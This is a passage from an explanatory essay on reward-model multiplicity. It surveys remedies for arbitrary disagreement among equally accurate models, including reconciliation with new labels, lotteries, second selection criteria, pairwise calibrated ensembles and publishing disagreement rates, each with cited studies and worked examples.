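Policies with similar average rewards may still give different advice. Variance-aware training makes bad outcomes rarer, but on disputed pairs it shifts the choice towards what the starting policy already tended to write.

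### Reconciling models with new labels

The remedies so far use only the models' own votes and scores. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreement to decide where to consult the data. Their procedure takes two models that predict probabilities and works as follows:

1. Find the cases on which the predictions differ by more than a chosen amount.
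2. Separate those where model A predicts the higher probability from those where model B does, and take a group that is large enough to measure.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for that group with the actual average outcome.
4. Shift the predictions of a model that is wrong about the group so that its average is correct.
5. Repeat until the models agree on almost every case.

Suppose that, across 1,000 preference pairs, model A predicts an average 70% chance that people prefer answer 1, and model B predicts 40%. People choose answer 1 in 62% of the pairs. Model B is 22 points too low, so the procedure raises its predictions for these pairs by 22 points. This reduces its mean squared error on them by 0.22², or about 0.048. Every correction reduces one model's error, and errors cannot fall below zero, so the procedure has to end.

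Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models cannot differ substantially if neither can be improved. Multiplicity arises in practice because developers pick models from a restricted class, such as networks with a particular architecture, and a corrected model may fall outside that class. Roth and colleagues promise agreement between models, but not that the models are right. In their example, God fixed the wet and dry days in advance by a random draw, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. If the only information is the date, past weather cannot distinguish that world from one in which each day's rain is a matter of chance.

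The procedure needs labelled examples from the population where the models will be used. The number depends on how closely the models have to agree, not on how complex they are. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error for one group's average is about 3 percentage points. For reward models, the labels would have to be human choices between the policy's own answers. Because those answers change during training, the developer would have to keep collecting new labels.

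Models that agree on probabilities may still disagree on preferences. If one corrected model gives answer 1 a 50.5% chance of being preferred and the other gives it 49.5%, they differ by only one percentage point but rank the two answers in opposite order. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues in which the models also have to agree on the best action. However, the corrections apply to pairs of answers, while a reward model has to give each answer a single score. After several corrections, answer 1 might beat answer 2, 2 beat 3, and 3 beat 1, which no set of scores can reproduce. The developer would have to train a new reward model to approximate the corrected predictions, and that training run would use a new random seed.

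*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) turned the idea into three practical methods and tested them with groups of 25 classifiers on four datasets about income, reoffending, moving house and travel time.

| Method | How it works | Change in disagreement when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier correction | Changes labels that the models' average prediction strongly contradicts | No consistent reduction |
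| Local patching | Shifts a model's prediction if its errors on similar labelled cases mostly go one way | Down 19–40% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | Corrects the worse of two models where they disagree, towards both the labels and the group's average | Down 91–99.8% |

Disagreement here means two models' predicted probabilities differ by more than five percentage points. Pairwise reconciliation changed accuracy by between −0.7% and +2.6% relative to averaging the models' predictions. Local patching alone lowered accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues got the best overall results by combining pairwise reconciliation with local patching, with or without outlier correction, because reconciliation cannot find a bias that all the models share.

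These corrections used a held-out fifth of each dataset, between about 1,200 and 17,600 labelled cases. Setting aside that many is feasible for preference data. Outlier correction is riskier for such data, because a label that contradicts every model may record a minority opinion rather than a mistake. In that case, flipping the label would bring the models closer together by removing evidence that people disagree.

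Nobody appears to have tried reconciliation on reward models. It is the most promising way to remove arbitrariness on questions like the one about the church organ, where new labels would show what people want. It would not resolve near-ties or disputed pairs too rare to form a measurable group. Roth and colleagues consider a case where two reconciled models still disagree on 1% of people, and suggest giving those people more expert attention or the more favourable prediction. At that rate, an assistant that writes 100 million answers a day would face a million disputed cases daily, and it is often unclear which of two answers would favour the person affected.

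### Drawing lots

A decision-maker could openly leave disputed cases to chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness often requires this when there are too few places for everyone who qualifies. Consistent choices across employers or hospitals can shut the same people out everywhere, as in Creel and Hellman's example, and prevent decision-makers from learning how the people they rejected would have done. A lottery avoids both problems, and it could give stronger candidates better odds.

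Creel and Hellman suggest holding such a lottery by picking a model at random from the Rashomon set. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, show why this may not randomize the selections enough. An employer that only wants qualified staff could choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants in over 3.2 million equally useful ways. Equally accurate models produce only a few of these selections, because they tend to rank the same people as risky.

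The researchers simulated a hospital with places for a quarter of its patients in a care programme for which 32% qualified. They produced equally accurate models in four ways, including resampling the data and shuffling its order. Two models' selections gave a patient the same outcome 95–99% of the time, depending on the method. Two random selections with as many qualified patients as the models' selections did so 80% of the time. Between 15% and 30% of qualified patients never got a place from any of the models. This is a reason not to pick a model by lottery, but it doesn't count against a lottery among patients. However, a hospital cannot choose directly from all the selections with equally many qualified patients, because it learns only later who was qualified.

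The case for lotteries weakens when nothing scarce is at stake. People with an equal claim to one kidney deserve an equal chance of getting it because they cannot all have it, but an assistant can give the better answer to everyone who asks about repairing a church organ. In that earlier example, 13 of 30 reward models preferred the muddled instructions, so drawing a model at random for each user would give muddled instructions to about 43% of users. If the two loan answers are equally good, the assistant could include both the recommendation and the considerations.

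Two parts of the argument for randomising still hold. An assistant's advice can create scarcity, for instance if it sends everyone in a city to the same small clinic. And if it is wrong in itself for one training seed to influence millions of people in the same direction, a separate lottery for each user would prevent that. But participants in Meyer and colleagues' survey strongly disliked random choices, so developers cannot assume that users would welcome a lottery. Randomising replaces a single hidden draw with many open ones, which makes the role of chance fairer and easier to defend but does not reduce it.

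### Choosing by a second criterion

If several models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them for a stated reason other than accuracy. American discrimination law gives companies an incentive to do this. A company can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the business needs it, but may still be liable if the other side shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Jain and colleagues note that some courts have made companies responsible for conducting a reasonable search for such alternatives.

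The simulation of hospital care shows the limits of searching only among trained models. The researchers divided the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients, so a ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. With the same shares of places and qualified patients as before, the four methods' best ratios were between 1.12 and 1.19. A selection with the same number of qualified patients could have had a ratio of 0.86. The researchers also cite evidence that a model that is less discriminatory in testing may not stay that way when it is used on new people.

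For a reward model, the second criterion might be accuracy on safety questions, or equally good judgments for users of different dialects. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiment, safety scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five retrainings would score about 4 points above average, and the best of twenty nearly 7 points above. Some of that lead would be due to luck on the test, so the developer should check the chosen model on fresh pairs.

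Validation accuracy cannot be the second criterion when the models are statistically tied. In their main medical experiments, Lockfisch and colleagues could statistically distinguish only two models from the best in their group. They also found that models that did well on validation images often did badly on test images.

A second criterion removes arbitrariness only from the judgments it covers. A reward model chosen for its safety score still ranks answers about the brother's loan in a way that nobody chose. The developer could add more criteria, but each one requires more retrained models to choose from. The developer should also write down the criteria before comparing the models.

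### Matching the range of human opinion

Averaging and reconciliation treat disagreement between models as noise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead build an ensemble whose disagreement represents disagreement among people. If 55% of people prefer the recommendation about the loan, reward models with 55% of the total weight should prefer it too. They measure the error as

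calibration error = average of (share of models preferring answer 1 − share of people preferring answer 1)²

An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this error is zero. There is no reason to expect an error near zero from reward models that differ only in their seed. In the earlier invented counts, 95% of people but only 57% of models preferred the clear organ instructions, while 55% of people and every model preferred the long answer about the necklace.

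Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error. The reasoning is similar to that behind an opinion poll. If a separate reward model could capture each person's preferences, the models of k randomly chosen people would have an expected error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that is 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. They also prove that a developer can drop models with extreme preferences with only a limited loss of calibration. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so they train one model at a time, fitting each to the error left by the previous ones and then readjusting the weights.

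The method needs several annotators for each pair. Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, one of which used model scores in place of human annotators. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single model that always picks the majority's answer. On a pair that divides people 55 to 45, such a model has a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20. Ensembles of only two to four models had lower error than this single model on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six. A Bradley–Terry model can also represent such a split as a small score gap, though best-of-n would still always return the majority's answer.

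Retraining could still produce a different ensemble. Halpern and colleagues explain that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares on every pair. Suppose half of people prefer frank advice about loans to cautious advice, and half prefer long answers about necklaces to short ones. One calibrated ensemble might contain a frank, long-winded model and a cautious, brief one, while another might contain a frank, brief model and a cautious, long-winded one. Both match the shares, but a user who picks the frank model gets long answers about necklaces from one ensemble and short ones from the other. The arbitrariness is now in which preferences each model combines, rather than in single preferences. Comparing independently trained ensembles would show how large this effect is, but the study did not do so.

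The result also depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then show answers from all the policies and leave the decision to the user, let users choose one policy, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. Picking at random is still a lottery, but the odds come from people's opinions rather than training seeds. Halpern and colleagues caution that on very contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than mirroring the population's opinions.

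### Publishing the disagreement rate

None of these remedies removes all arbitrariness, so a developer could at least publish how much remains. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that multiplicity should be a core part of evaluating models for safety-critical uses.

The reported disagreement should be for the system people use. If a developer deploys an average of five reward models, the disagreement among the five overstates the system's instability, so the developer should report the disagreement between two independent ensembles. If the ensemble can abstain, the developer should report how often it does so and what happens to the disputed pairs, because a low conflict rate means little if the ensemble left a quarter of the pairs to the starting policy. The developer should also state whether the comparison varied the base model.

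| Remedy | Effect on arbitrary judgments | Known tests on reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores or weights | Removes some, hides near-ties | Ensembles improved answers, but stability is unmeasured |
| Abstain | Moves disputed pairs to a default or to annotators | None |
| Variance-aware training | Moves disputed choices towards the starting policy | Policies' average quality varied less |
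| Reconcile | Removes those that new labels can settle | None |
| Draw lots | Makes chance open without reducing it | None |
| Use a second criterion | Removes those the criterion covers | None as a remedy |
| Pairwise calibration | Moves them to how preferences combine | Small ensembles matched human opinion better than any single majority model |
| Disclose | Leaves them in place but in view | None |
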